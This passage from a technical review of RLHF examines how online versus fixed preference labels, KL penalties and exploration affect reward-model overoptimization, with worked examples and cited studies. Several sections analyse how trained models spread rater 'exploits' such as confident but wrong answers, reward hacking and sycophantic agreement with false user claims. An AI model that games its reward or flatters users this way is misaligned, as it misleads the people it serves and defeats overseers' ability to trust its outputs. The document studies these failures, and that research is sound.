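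The calculation optimistically assumes that the reward model measures the gap correctly after round one, even though two informative pairs provide little evidence. The exploit wins both pairs 56% of the time, which is consistent with any large gap, and wins only one 38% of the time, which suggests no gap. There is also a 14% chance that the first 2,000 outputs contain no example of the exploit. A real run would be less smooth, and the exploit's share might stay flat in one round or overshoot in another.

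### How much of the growth comes from fresh labels?

Once the reward model's estimate of the gap is correct, more labels don't increase the growth. Four rounds that each multiply by 9 give a factor of 6,561, as does a single round with $\beta = 0.125$. Developers with a fixed dataset and a penalty a quarter as strong would therefore also reach 87%, if eight examples were enough to measure the gap. Eight examples would usually show the gap's direction, since an output that wins 75% of its comparisons wins at least five out of eight 89% of the time.

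Moving the reference every round weakens the penalty in the same way. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, keep the original model as the reference throughout. They point out that small steps from a moving reference add up until the estimated reward dominates the final model.

If every round instead restarts from the original model with the same penalty, the share rises to 0.9% and stays there, because each round multiplies the original odds by 9 rather than building on the previous round. Raters see about 2, 18, 18 and 18 exploit outputs, a total of 56, or seven times the offline count. The extra labels make the estimate of the gap more precise but don't change the share. Asghari and colleagues' "periodic" version restarts this way.

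A fixed reference holds the exploit down only if the penalty is strong enough. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Xiong and colleagues use in their experiments, one round would multiply the odds by 59,049 and take the share from 0.1% to 98%. (Their rewards are on a different scale, so this shows how sensitive the example is and doesn't predict what their models would do.)

The example also leaves out competition from better outputs. Suppose another 0.1% of outputs are real improvements, which raters prefer to ordinary ones 80% of the time. With a moving reference, the odds of an improvement against an ordinary output grow 16-fold per round. The exploit's share then peaks at about 12% after three rounds and falls to 9% after the fourth, when improvements make up 90% of outputs. A small difference in approval can reverse the outcome because it compounds with each round.

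### Waiting for the first example

If the exploit starts at 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the first 1,000 pairs contain no example 82% of the time, since $0.9999^{2{,}000} \approx 0.82$. If the reward model reflected the gap even without an example, the exploit would still reach 40% after four rounds, about one round behind the original schedule. Making an exploit ten times rarer adds about one round to its spread but makes the expected wait for a first example ten times longer.

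Online collection doesn't shorten this wait if the model's other changes leave the exploit's share unchanged. Four rounds of 1,000 pairs have a 45% chance of containing no example of the exploit, the same as 4,000 pairs drawn at the start. But training may change the share indirectly. If raters reward confidence in general, an exploit that depends on extreme confidence will become more common before anyone has seen it.

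The more outputs raters see, the rarer an exploit can be and still turn up. For a 95% chance of at least one example, the expected number has to be about three, so an exploit would have to appear in 0.15% of outputs if raters see 2,000. Xiong and colleagues cite 1.4 million comparisons collected during training for Meta's Llama 2. With that many, an exploit in one output per million would be common enough to turn up, although a single example among millions of labels might not noticeably affect a reward model.

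The outputs in a fixed dataset can come from a different model than the one that will train on it. Zhao and colleagues note that outside data can expose a model to behavior it wouldn't yet reliably produce. If another model wrote the 4,000 pairs and used the exploit in 5% of its outputs, raters would see 400 examples before training began. A fixed dataset can therefore contain more evidence about an exploit than several rounds of sampling from a model that rarely produces it.

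### Why offline methods need broader coverage

Formal results express this dependence on the starting model as a ratio. For a trained model $\pi$ and the model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that supplied the labeled outputs, the ratio is

$$\max_{x,y}\ \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

A large ratio means the trained model often produces something raters seldom or never saw. In the illustrative example, the exploit's ratio is about 9 after one round and 868 after four.

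*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses this ratio to compare DPO on a fixed dataset with reinforcement learning against a frozen reward model. They call the second method "online", but neither method collects new human labels. They prove that DPO needs global coverage, meaning that one constant bounds the ratio for every possible model. Reinforcement learning needs only local coverage, meaning that the ratio is bounded for models within a limited KL divergence of the reference.

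Their counterexample for DPO has three possible outputs, of which the reference model writes only $y_1$ and $y_2$. DPO fits the rewards of these two almost perfectly, but both are too low by the same small amount, $\delta$. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between rewards, so the error is undetectable from the labels. The two outputs receive a total probability of only $e^{-\delta/\beta}$, and the rest goes to $y_3$, which no rater has judged. With $\delta = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.5$, $y_3$ gets 9.5%. Because the reference model never writes $y_3$, the KL divergence is infinite and the true objective falls to $-\infty$. Real language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, but they give most texts a probability small enough to make a global bound useless.

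Reinforcement learning avoids this failure because it computes the KL penalty on outputs that the current model has just written. If the reward model's scores stay between $-R'$ and $R'$, the trained model's KL divergence from the reference is at most $2R'/\beta$. Song and colleagues then bound the shortfall from the best achievable objective by a multiple of

$$C_{\text{local}}\,\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

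where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the reference model's outputs. For DPO the bound has the same form, but with the larger global constant. Both results assume that a bounded reward function generates the labels through the Bradley-Terry formula, and that the learned reward is accurate on outputs like those in the dataset.

Local coverage is weaker protection than it may appear, because a rare exploit can become common even when KL divergence is kept modest. If the reference model writes an exploit once in 220,000 samples, training could raise it to 10% of all outputs, a 22,000-fold increase, at a KL divergence of only about 0.9.

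Song and colleagues also tested whether new samples help without labels. Their method, HyPO, adds a KL penalty to DPO, computed on unlabeled outputs from the current model. On Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge, a 2.8-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 50.5% with HyPO and 44.4% with DPO. Its KL divergence from the reference model was 49 with HyPO and 69 with DPO. Some of the advantage of online methods thus comes from constraining the model's outputs, which requires no new information about what people like.

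For language models, even the weaker conditions are hard to meet. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) drop the Bradley-Terry formula and allow circular preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They assume only that the true preference function belongs to a known finite set, and prove that the error from a fixed dataset shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $C$ measures coverage and $n$ is the number of labels. They doubt that $C$ is ever small in practice. In one published training run, the average probability ratio exceeded $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion, and they measured an average KL divergence of 456 between two sizes of Google's Gemma model.

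These ratios compare exact texts, but the same answer can be written in many ways, so the share of a whole kind of output, such as overconfident answers, may change far less. A reward model also generalizes across texts. In an example from Song and colleagues, three outputs have the features $(1, 0)$, $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and $(0, 1)$. If reward is a linear function of the features and raters prefer the second output to the first, the third must score even higher, although nobody has judged it. If the features measure confidence, labels on mild examples are enough to raise the reward of an extreme one.

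Pessimism is an offline way to handle poor coverage. Xiong and colleagues subtract an estimate of uncertainty from the reward, so that outputs unlike the labeled ones score lower. If reward is linear in known features and raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula, their method does nearly as well as any model whose outputs the dataset covers well. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) trains the reward model to give low scores to the outputs it would otherwise select, provided that it still fits the labels. With this change, the highest-scoring of several summaries beat human-written ones 39.2% of the time, up from 32.0%. Pessimism discourages exploits that are missing from the dataset, but those that appear there often enough keep their high scores because the labels support them.

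### What new labels add

Kim and colleagues study how quickly DPO with repeated labeling approaches its target, the best model under the raters' true reward and a fixed KL penalty. In their analysis, a first set of labels narrows the possible targets to a region around the true one. If the set is large enough, every model in that region covers the target better than the starting model did. The next set of labels, collected on responses from a model in that region, is then more informative and shrinks the region further.

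The number of labels needed to bring the error down to $\varepsilon$ is, up to constants,

$$C \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} \ \text{ with repeated sampling}, \qquad \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ with a fixed dataset from the starting model}$$

where $C$ again measures coverage. To halve the error, an offline learner has to quadruple its labels, while an online learner needs only a constant number more. The offline figure is a worst case for any method, including DPO. Kim and colleagues construct it from a starting model that nearly always writes one particular output, although the target spreads its probability almost evenly over many.

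The proof assumes that raters answer exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts and that their preferences don't change. It also assumes that the reward is linear in known features, so some model in the family under study matches the target exactly. Finally, it assumes that the target's outputs vary in every feature and that coverage worsens smoothly with distance from the target. Each round needs roughly $C$ labels, and $C$ can grow exponentially with the target's distance from the starting model.

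The original model remains the reference throughout, so the target share in the illustrative example is 0.9%. The theorem is about reaching that share accurately with few labels. It doesn't imply the rise to 87%, which requires a moving reference or a weaker penalty.

Kim and colleagues also show that two rounds are enough if developers choose the outputs for labeling by a rule that they can compute before training. Most of the gain from adaptivity comes from very few rounds, as in the batched-bandit results, and better selection can replace part of the adaptivity.

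### Deliberate exploration

Sampling from the current model is passive exploration, because nothing encourages the model to write unusual outputs. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove how badly it can fail. They take a problem with only two possible outputs, the better of which is extremely rare under the starting model. Online DPO labels one pair per round, and with constant probability it stays far from the best model for at least

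$$\tfrac12\, e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

rounds. For $\beta = 0.05$ this is only 6 rounds, but for $\beta = 0.02$ it is about 260 and for $\beta = 0.01$ about 134,000. A weak penalty allows the best model to lie far from the starting one, so the output it depends on can be very rare at first. The result requires $\beta$ to be below about 0.087, so it doesn't apply to the example with $\beta = 0.5$, but the failure has the same cause as the missing exploit there.

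This is consistent with Kim and colleagues' finding that passive sampling works well, because their guarantee applies once each round has about $C$ labels, and $C$ is exponentially large in Xie and colleagues' example. Passive sampling may take extremely long to find something to reinforce, although it is fast after that.

Xie and colleagues' remedy, XPO, adds one term to the loss that online DPO minimizes:

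$$\alpha \sum_i \log \pi(\tilde y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $\tilde y_i$ is an output sampled from the original model and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the term. Minimizing the term lowers the probability of texts that the original model tends to write and raises the probability of others. If raters like the new outputs, the model has found an improvement, and if they don't, training on their labels corrects the mistake. Each pair in XPO contains one output from the current model and one from the original, because Xie and colleagues find that drawing both from the current model can stop it from exploring.

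To reach an error of $\varepsilon$, XPO needs a number of labels proportional to $C_{\text{cov}}/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors and terms that depend on the range of rewards. $C_{\text{cov}}$ measures coverage by the best possible set of outputs, so a poor starting model doesn't increase it. In the two-output problem it is at most 2. The theorem assumes that raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the family of models being trained includes the best one, and that there is a limit on how far any model in the family can move from the reference. It also assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the loss, which is hard because the extra term makes the loss non-convex.

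Xiong and colleagues explore with a second model, chosen to disagree with the main one where the reward is most uncertain. With $d$ features, they need about

$$\frac{d^2}{\gamma^2 \varepsilon^2}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{2 + e^{-B} + e^{B}}$$

labels and no initial coverage, again assuming a linear reward and Bradley-Terry raters. $B$ limits the size of the rewards. The factor $1/\gamma^2$ is about 26 for $B = 1$ and about 22,600 for $B = 5$, because labels reveal little about the size of a gap when one output nearly always wins.

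Nobody can calculate this uncertainty exactly for a neural network, so developers use substitutes. Xiong and colleagues list comparing models saved at different points in training, varying the randomness of sampling, and using a reward model to pick the best of several outputs. Picking the best of eight would raise an exploit from 0.1% to about 0.8% of the outputs that raters see, but only if the reward model already ranked it first. This method therefore speeds the spread of exploits that the reward model scores highly but does little to reveal others.

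The practical evidence for exploration bonuses is thin. Xie and colleagues ran three rounds on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, using another model's preferences as labels. XPO, which includes the bonus, scored 29.4 on the AlpacaEval 2 chat benchmark and 27.2 on Arena-Hard, compared with 27.3 and 24.9 for the same procedure without it. The researchers caution that repeated runs can differ by three or four points, which is more than either gain.

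Later theory suggests that a poor starting model is harder to escape. As Kim and colleagues summarize it, *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) proves that, in the worst case, any learner, online or offline, needs about as many samples as the starting model's coverage of the target requires. This seems to conflict with XPO's guarantee. The results may differ because the 2025 paper is about computation, as its subtitle indicates, whereas XPO's guarantee bounds the number of labels and assumes the computation can be done.

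### Rater errors count as preferences

All of these theorems take the raters' preference as the goal. The true reward, $r^*$, is by assumption whatever function generates the labels, and the best model is the one that does best on $r^*$ after the KL penalty. Suppose that $r^*$ has two parts:

$$r^*(x,y) = q(x,y) + e(x,y)$$

where $q$ is quality under the standard that raters were meant to apply and $e$ is their systematic error. In the illustrative example, suppose that experts with plenty of time would prefer the ordinary output to the exploit three times out of four. The quality gap is then $-\ln 3$, the raters' error adds $2 \ln 3$, and the sum is the $\ln 3$ that the labels show. If the exploit were a real improvement, the labels would look exactly the same.

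After four rounds with a moving reference, raters would prefer the trained model's output to an ordinary one 72% of the time, while experts would prefer it 28% of the time. The trained model is much better than the starting model when measured by $r^*$, the measure used in the theorems.

A proof that online collection learns preferences from fewer labels therefore also applies to the raters' consistent errors, but it gives no reason to expect the model to learn those errors first. In the example, how fast an output spreads depends on its starting share and on how strongly raters favor it, so an honest improvement that matched the exploit on both would spread just as fast.

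Xie and colleagues hope that exploration will take models beyond human ability, because checking a proof or program is often much easier than writing one. But when raters can't check the responses, the exploration bonus exposes them to more that could mislead them.

Ye and colleagues allow for rater error informally. They note that labelers make mistakes when they lack time, attention or care, and they treat the strength of the KL penalty as a measure of how much developers trust the labels. Developers who trust their raters less can strengthen the penalty, but this also holds back improvements.

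## What do fresh labels do to the errors of a reward model?

Fresh labels can correct a reward model's errors, because raters reject the outputs it scores too highly once they see them. With fixed labels, raters never see those outputs, and training can keep producing more of them. Fresh labels can't correct errors that the raters themselves make consistently.

### Why a model drifts toward reward-model errors

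A reward model fitted to a limited dataset scores some outputs too high and others too low. Training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, whether or not the scores are accurate. The trained model's outputs are therefore overrated on average, even if the errors were balanced at the start. The errors also tend to grow as the trained model changes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) points out that reinforcement learning keeps applying the reward model to new outputs, which may be unlike anything it was fitted on.

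Suppose a starting model writes ordinary outputs 94.9% of the time, good ones 5% and garbled ones 0.1%. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. Raters would agree with the scores for ordinary and good outputs but would give garbled ones −1. As before, the best model under a KL penalty has each starting share multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the shares add up to 100%.

| $\beta$ | Garbled share | Predicted reward | True reward |
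|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 1/2 | 4% | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| 1/3 | 17% | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| 1/4 | 45% | 1.31 | −0.04 |
| 1/5 | 72% | 1.69 | −0.48 |

As the penalty weakens, predicted reward keeps rising, but true reward peaks and then falls below its starting value. A single error about one output in a thousand is enough to cause this overoptimization.

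The drift also makes the error easy to correct. Raters see about two garbled outputs in 1,000 pairs from the starting model, compared with about 895 in 1,000 pairs from the model trained with $\beta = 1/4$. If the reward model then scores garbled outputs at −1, as raters do, retraining the original model with the same $\beta$ gives a true reward of 0.74 instead of −0.04. One round of new labels may not be enough, because the corrected reward model can have other errors that only show up when a model is trained against it.

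Some reward model errors are due to chance. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) considers a starting model that chooses equally often among three options. The dataset covers the best option well but contains only one comparison involving the worst. If the worst option's reward is one unit lower than the other option's, raters who follow the Bradley-Terry formula still prefer it 27% of the time, so that one label may well be misleading. With eleven such comparisons, the worst option would win a majority only about 5% of the time.

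Rashidinejad and Tian prove that DPO and several related methods can overreact to such a label. For any dataset size, they construct a case where, with at least 10% probability, the trained model scores more than 0.15 below the best available model on a reward scale from 0 to 1. Staying close to the starting model doesn't prevent this. In their illustration, the starting model already chooses the bad option a third of the time.

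Chance can also make a good option look bad, and training then makes a good starting model worse. Online collection is less suited to correcting this error than to correcting overrating. The model writes overrated outputs more often, so raters soon see them, but it writes underrated outputs less often, and raters may not see them again.

### Overoptimization in DPO

DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) compare it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They prove that any model PPO could reach by exploiting a reward model fitted to the dataset also minimizes the DPO loss. The DPO loss also has other minimizers, including some that PPO would rule out.

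Their example resembles Song and colleagues' three-output case but has only one preference pair, in which $y_1$ beats $y_2$. The reference model writes each of these half the time. If the trained model writes them with probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is

$$\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The loss is zero whenever $b = 0$, however small $a$ is, so a model that writes $y_1$ 10% of the time and an unlabeled output, $y_3$, 90% of the time fits the data perfectly. PPO again avoids $y_3$, which the reference model never writes. The example is extreme, since a loss of zero implies an infinite reward gap between $y_1$ and $y_2$. The loss also permits the shift to $y_3$ without favoring it.

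Xu and colleagues also ran a small simulation with eight prompts and eight possible responses. DPO raised the probability of one unlabeled response from 11% to 23%. The reward model also overrated unlabeled responses, but PPO still learned the best answers because of its KL penalty. The researchers attribute both errors to the preference dataset's narrow coverage.

In real language models, DPO moves probability away from the labeled responses, even the winning ones. Tang and colleagues found that the winning responses in their datasets became less likely during training, most sharply in the offline runs. Models trained offline often learned to rank a pair correctly by making both responses less likely, the loser more so. The lost probability has to go to texts that nobody has labeled.

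This movement isn't necessarily harmful. Rafailov and colleagues expect some of it because developers usually fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses first, and any move away from that model then makes those responses less likely. In their experiments, the model's summaries improved at first as this happened and only later got worse.

In those experiments, Rafailov and colleagues trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. They tried DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which use the same pairs with different loss functions. They ran each method with seven strengths of KL penalty and used GPT-4 to judge how often the model's summary beat the one in the dataset. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. With weak penalties, most runs peaked after a quarter of the data and then declined,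 so a model can overoptimize before it has seen every pair once. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest was more resistant, especially with IPO.

The win rates followed a curve that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had found for ordinary RLHF:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

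where $\alpha$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. For small $d$ the first term dominates and quality rises. It peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/b - 1}$ and then falls. The match is suggestive rather than strong, since Rafailov and colleagues found that a simple quadratic in $d$ fits about as well.

Length was one feature the models exploited. Smaller models, and models under a tighter KL penalty, relied on it more. But correcting for length in the training objective didn't stop overoptimization and may have made it worse, so length can't fully explain overoptimization.

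Because people supplied the labels and GPT-4 judged the results, these experiments can't separate the two kinds of failure. A falling win rate might mean that the model wrote summaries the raters would have rejected, or that it learned something the raters liked and GPT-4 did not.

### An early test on Atari games

The idea of collecting labels throughout training is older than RLHF for language models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Raters compared video clips one or two seconds long, a reward model learned from their choices, and the programs trained on the reward model's predictions. Raters kept providing labels throughout training, but at a decreasing rate, so that the reward model was useful early and could still adapt later.

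Christiano and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time to see which mattered. When they collected all the labels at the beginning of training, while the program played more or less at random, it performed poorly. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies repeating the same sequence of moves. The researchers explain that the program's behavior changes as it trains, so a reward model fitted to early clips captures only part of the true reward. Maximizing that part can produce bizarre play.

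"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" concluded that human feedback generally has to be interwoven with training. Its evidence is narrower, because the labels in this test, 5,500 for each Atari run, came from a program that compared the clips' true game scores. A game-playing agent also starts out knowing nothing, so its early clips contain little good play. A language model can already write good answers at the start, so labels on its first outputs are likely to be more informative.

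### New outputs with old labels

Tang and colleagues tested whether a language model benefits from training on its own new outputs when no new labels arrive. They used four public datasets: Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers side by side. A gold judge with 11 billion parameters relabeled the pairs. The offline model, the online model and the preference model that ranked the online model's outputs each had 770 million parameters.

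On all four datasets, the performance of both the online and offline models first rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. The online model was generally better at the same KL divergence, and its peak was always higher, with the largest gains on summaries and helpfulness. Better tuning is unlikely to explain this advantage, because the researchers tried many settings for the offline model but used one fixed set for the online model.

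The advantage is surprising, since both models depend on the same labels. Tang and colleagues tested five explanations.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training covers more varied outputs | Train offline on all the pairs from an online run, in shuffled order | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The offline responses are too poor | Train offline on pairs written by the finished online model | Slightly better than the starting model, with a low win rate |
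| The preference model ranks pairs more accurately than the offline model does | Compare ranking accuracy with win rate | It is more accurate, but accuracy doesn't predict win rate |
| The loss function compares responses instead of imitating good ones | Train only on the winner of each pair | The gap remains, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The models are too small | Train models with up to 11 billion parameters | The gap shrinks slowly |

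The shuffling test is the most informative. Offline training on the saved pairs in their original order would repeat the online run, so shuffling changes only when the model trains on each pair. Light shuffling did no harm, but heavy shuffling removed most of the benefit. The model seems to learn most from a pair when it might currently write those responses itself. Consistent with this, offline training on new datasets worked better if at least one response in each pair came from the starting model.

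Online training in this sense doesn't correct the preference model. As the online model changed, the preference model agreed less and less with the gold judge about the new outputs, and nobody supplied labels to fix this. Tang and colleagues think this partly explains the eventual decline. Their online model makes better use of the old labels, but errors in those labels can still affect it.

### Four rounds of new labels

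In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied what happens when new labels arrive. They trained a language model with 410 million parameters for four rounds. In each round, the latest model wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a gold judge with 7 billion parameters labeled the pairs. They then trained a new reward model, with either 70 or 160 million parameters, on the labels and trained the language model against it for 6,000 steps. The KL penalty was very weak ($\beta = 0.0001$), so it did little to prevent overoptimization. They repeated nearly every experiment with eight random seeds.

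After one round, overoptimization was severe, and the gold judge's average score dropped below zero once KL divergence passed about 200. When the researchers pooled the labels from all rounds and restarted the language model from its original version each time, the reward model's scores came closer to the gold judge's in every round. The language model also reached higher gold scores at the same KL divergence. The gains became small after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four.

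The averages also hide some disagreement. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of scores from the reward model and the gold judge. In every round, the two distributions grew further apart again at high KL divergence. The reward model is most accurate near labeled outputs, and training eventually moves past them.

Pooling all the labels worked best, but it also meant that by the fourth round the reward model had four times as many labels as in the first. More labels reduce overoptimization even when they aren't fresh. Wolf and colleagues didn't compare pooling with collecting 4,000 labels at the start, so their main result doesn't isolate the benefit of fresh labels.

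A second version gives better evidence because it trained the reward model on only the newest 1,000 labels, so the amount of data was the same in every round. The reward model still overoptimized much less, and gold scores stayed positive even at high KL divergence. The benefit must therefore come from which outputs the judge labeled. Sampling 1,000 labels from all rounds worked slightly better, though not as well as using every label.

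The researchers also tried combining the reward models from different rounds by averaging their scores or their parameters. With the smaller reward models, this worked no better than using the latest one. With the larger ones, averaging the scores, or taking the lowest score for each output, worked almost as well as pooling the labels.

Restarting from the original language model was as important as the choice of data. When each round continued from the previous round's model, the model overoptimized in the first and second rounds. Its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth, although the same method of sampling labels led to steady improvement when every round restarted from the original model. Wolf and colleagues think long training had made the model's outputs too uniform for later rounds to change them much. Starting each round partway between the previous round's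 starting point and its result worked better, but some badly overoptimized runs never recovered.

New labels can therefore correct a reward model without fixing the language model that was trained on its mistakes. Continuing training from the latest model also moves the reference for the KL penalty, which let a rare exploit compound over several rounds in the earlier example.

Repeatedly correcting a reward model is not guaranteed to converge. Wolf and colleagues call a reward model stable if it stays the same after a language model trains against it, a judge labels the new outputs, and the reward model is refitted. A known theorem guarantees steady progress toward a stable reward model if, among other conditions, small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the language model's outputs. Reinforcement learning generally violates this condition, because a slight change in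 scores can make a very different output the best one. In principle, each round could fix one error and expose another. Wolf and colleagues found steady improvement over four rounds, but they tested only small models on one kind of task.

### Which "online"?

Sun and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that fully online training is vulnerable to reward hacking, and that training offline for a few rounds, usually fewer than ten, is much less vulnerable.

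Their evidence comes from versions of Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, with a 340-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge. They measured how often each trained model beat its starting point on held-out chat prompts. The results below are for the method they recommend.

| Training | 8B win rate | 70B win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Offline, on responses scored by the gold judge | 70.2% | 77.1% |
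| Online, against the gold judge itself | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| Online, against a frozen reward model learned from the offline labels | 57.3% | 52.9% |

Online training performed best when the gold judge scored every new output and worst when a learned reward model did. With the learned reward model, predicted reward kept rising while the gold judge's score fell. The win rates for these runs come from the checkpoint that the gold judge scored highest, so they don't include the worst of the decline.

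In each round of Sun and colleagues' "iterative offline" training, the current model writes new responses, the gold judge scores them, and the model trains on the results. This is batched collection as defined here, because the judge scores outputs of the changing model. Over three rounds, the 70-billion-parameter model's win rate rose from 75.9% to 85.2% and then 90.3%, though the later rounds also used new prompts. Repeated online training against the gold judge reached 90.1%, so the advantage of continuous scoring had disappeared by the third round.

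The claim about reward hacking thus compares an "online" method without new judgments to an "offline" method with new judgments. Wolf and colleagues' procedure is much closer to the "offline" method, although they present it as a refinement of ordinary RLHF. The table sorts the experiments by whether they included new judgments.

| Experiment | New judgments during training? | Result |
|---|---|---|
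| Christiano and colleagues, labels only at the start | No | Poor and sometimes bizarre play |
| Tang and colleagues, "online" | No | Better than offline, then declines |
| Sun and colleagues, "online" with a learned reward model | No | Small gain, then declines |
| Sun and colleagues, "iterative offline" | Yes, each round | Improves over three rounds |
| Wolf and colleagues, "iterated" | Yes, each round | Less overoptimization, with small gains after three rounds |

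The results are consistent when sorted this way. Training on new outputs can get more out of old labels, but it eventually exploits the errors in those labels unless new labels are collected.

Sun and colleagues may still be right that fewer rounds are safer when the reward model is frozen, since each round limits how far the model can move before someone checks it. But they didn't test this separately, because their online runs with a learned reward model differ from their iterative offline runs in both the number of updates and the source of the scores.

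### What a gold judge cannot reveal

Most of this evidence comes from simulations that follow a design by Gao and colleagues, who trained a second reward model on a gold judge's labels and measured how far its scores departed from the judge's. Tang, Wolf, Sun and their colleagues use versions of this design, as do Asghari and colleagues in their 2026 comparison of collection schedules.

Because the gold judge is correct by definition, rater exploits can't appear in these simulations. Suppose that the outputs scored at 2 in the earlier table of garbled outputs are instead polished but wrong, and that raters really do value them at 2, while careful experts would value them at −1. Fresh labels then no longer correct anything, and at $\beta = 1/4$ the wrong answers still make up 45% of outputs after the reward model is refitted. The average reward would be 1.31 according to a gold judge that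 copied the raters, but −0.04 according to the experts. The reward model would also be stable in Wolf and colleagues' sense, because each new round of labels would be consistent with it.

Christiano and colleagues used human raters in their main experiments. On most of the Atari games, human labels worked about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. The researchers suggest that this was because the raters made mistakes, disagreed with one another and worked at an uneven pace. When fitting the reward model, they allowed for mistakes by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time. That assumption accounts for inattention, but not for agent behavior that reliably fools people.

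A simulation could represent a rater exploit by using a weaker judge to supply the labels and a stronger one to grade the results. The experiments by Tang, Wolf, Sun and their colleagues use the same judge for both tasks.

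## Can training on a fixed dataset still produce outputs that fool raters?

A model can learn to fool people without any new human judgments. In DPO on a fixed dataset, raters never see new outputs, so the model can't discover by trial and error which wrong answers they will accept. But the existing labels may already favor an exploit. A reward model may also learn the raters' weakness from those labels, and reinforcement learning may then search for outputs that take advantage of it. Or the outputs in the dataset may come from another model that has already learned what people approve of.

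### Labels that already favor an exploit

The best-studied example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users when it should correct them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its source in the helpfulness comparisons from Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset. They described each pair of responses with 23 features and used logistic regression to see which features predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors. Other things being equal, raters also favored truthful responses, so the two preferences conflict when a user is wrong.

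Agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user's claim is invalid. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model grade both how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They applied this to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, which contains comparisons by people in five countries.

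| Dataset | Preferred response agrees more | Equally | Less | Gap (more minus less) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

The gaps are modest and often largest where the user was right, with some exceptions. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Whether a fixed dataset favors sycophancy thus depends heavily on who labeled it and what they thought they were judging.

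The grader seems reliable enough for this purpose, since it matched the majority label of three human judges on 92% of 299 test items. But the comparison is observational. The two responses in a Chatbot Arena pair usually come from different models, so the more agreeable one may have won for another reason.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that a model could learn a general link between agreement and reward from users who were mostly right. Training could then produce sycophancy even if every label were correct. That sycophancy would be a rater exploit if raters would approve of it, and a reward-model error otherwise.

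The evidence on confidence and length is more scattered. Wen and colleagues cite studies in which people approved of flawed answers that were assertive or long. In another study they cite, researchers fitted a reward model to upvotes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, then trained a model against it. That model wrote longer answers of lower quality.

### How training enlarges a small bias

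A gap of a few points in the labels can become a large change in behavior. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. Take a prompt that contains a false claim, and let $p$ be the share of the starting model's responses that agree with it. For the best model under a KL penalty, their result is equivalent to

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{agrees}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{corrects}\big]}$$

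where both averages are over the starting model's responses. Agreement becomes more common if the fraction on the right is above 1.

Suppose that raters prefer agreement to correction 55% of the time, and that all agreeing responses are equally good, as are all corrections. (This 10-point gap is about the same as the overall gap in HH-RLHF, although the HH-RLHF figure includes ties and valid claims.) With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $(55/45)^{10} \approx 7.4$. A model that agreed with false claims 20% of the time before training would then agree with them 65% of the time, or 27% with $\beta = 0.5$.

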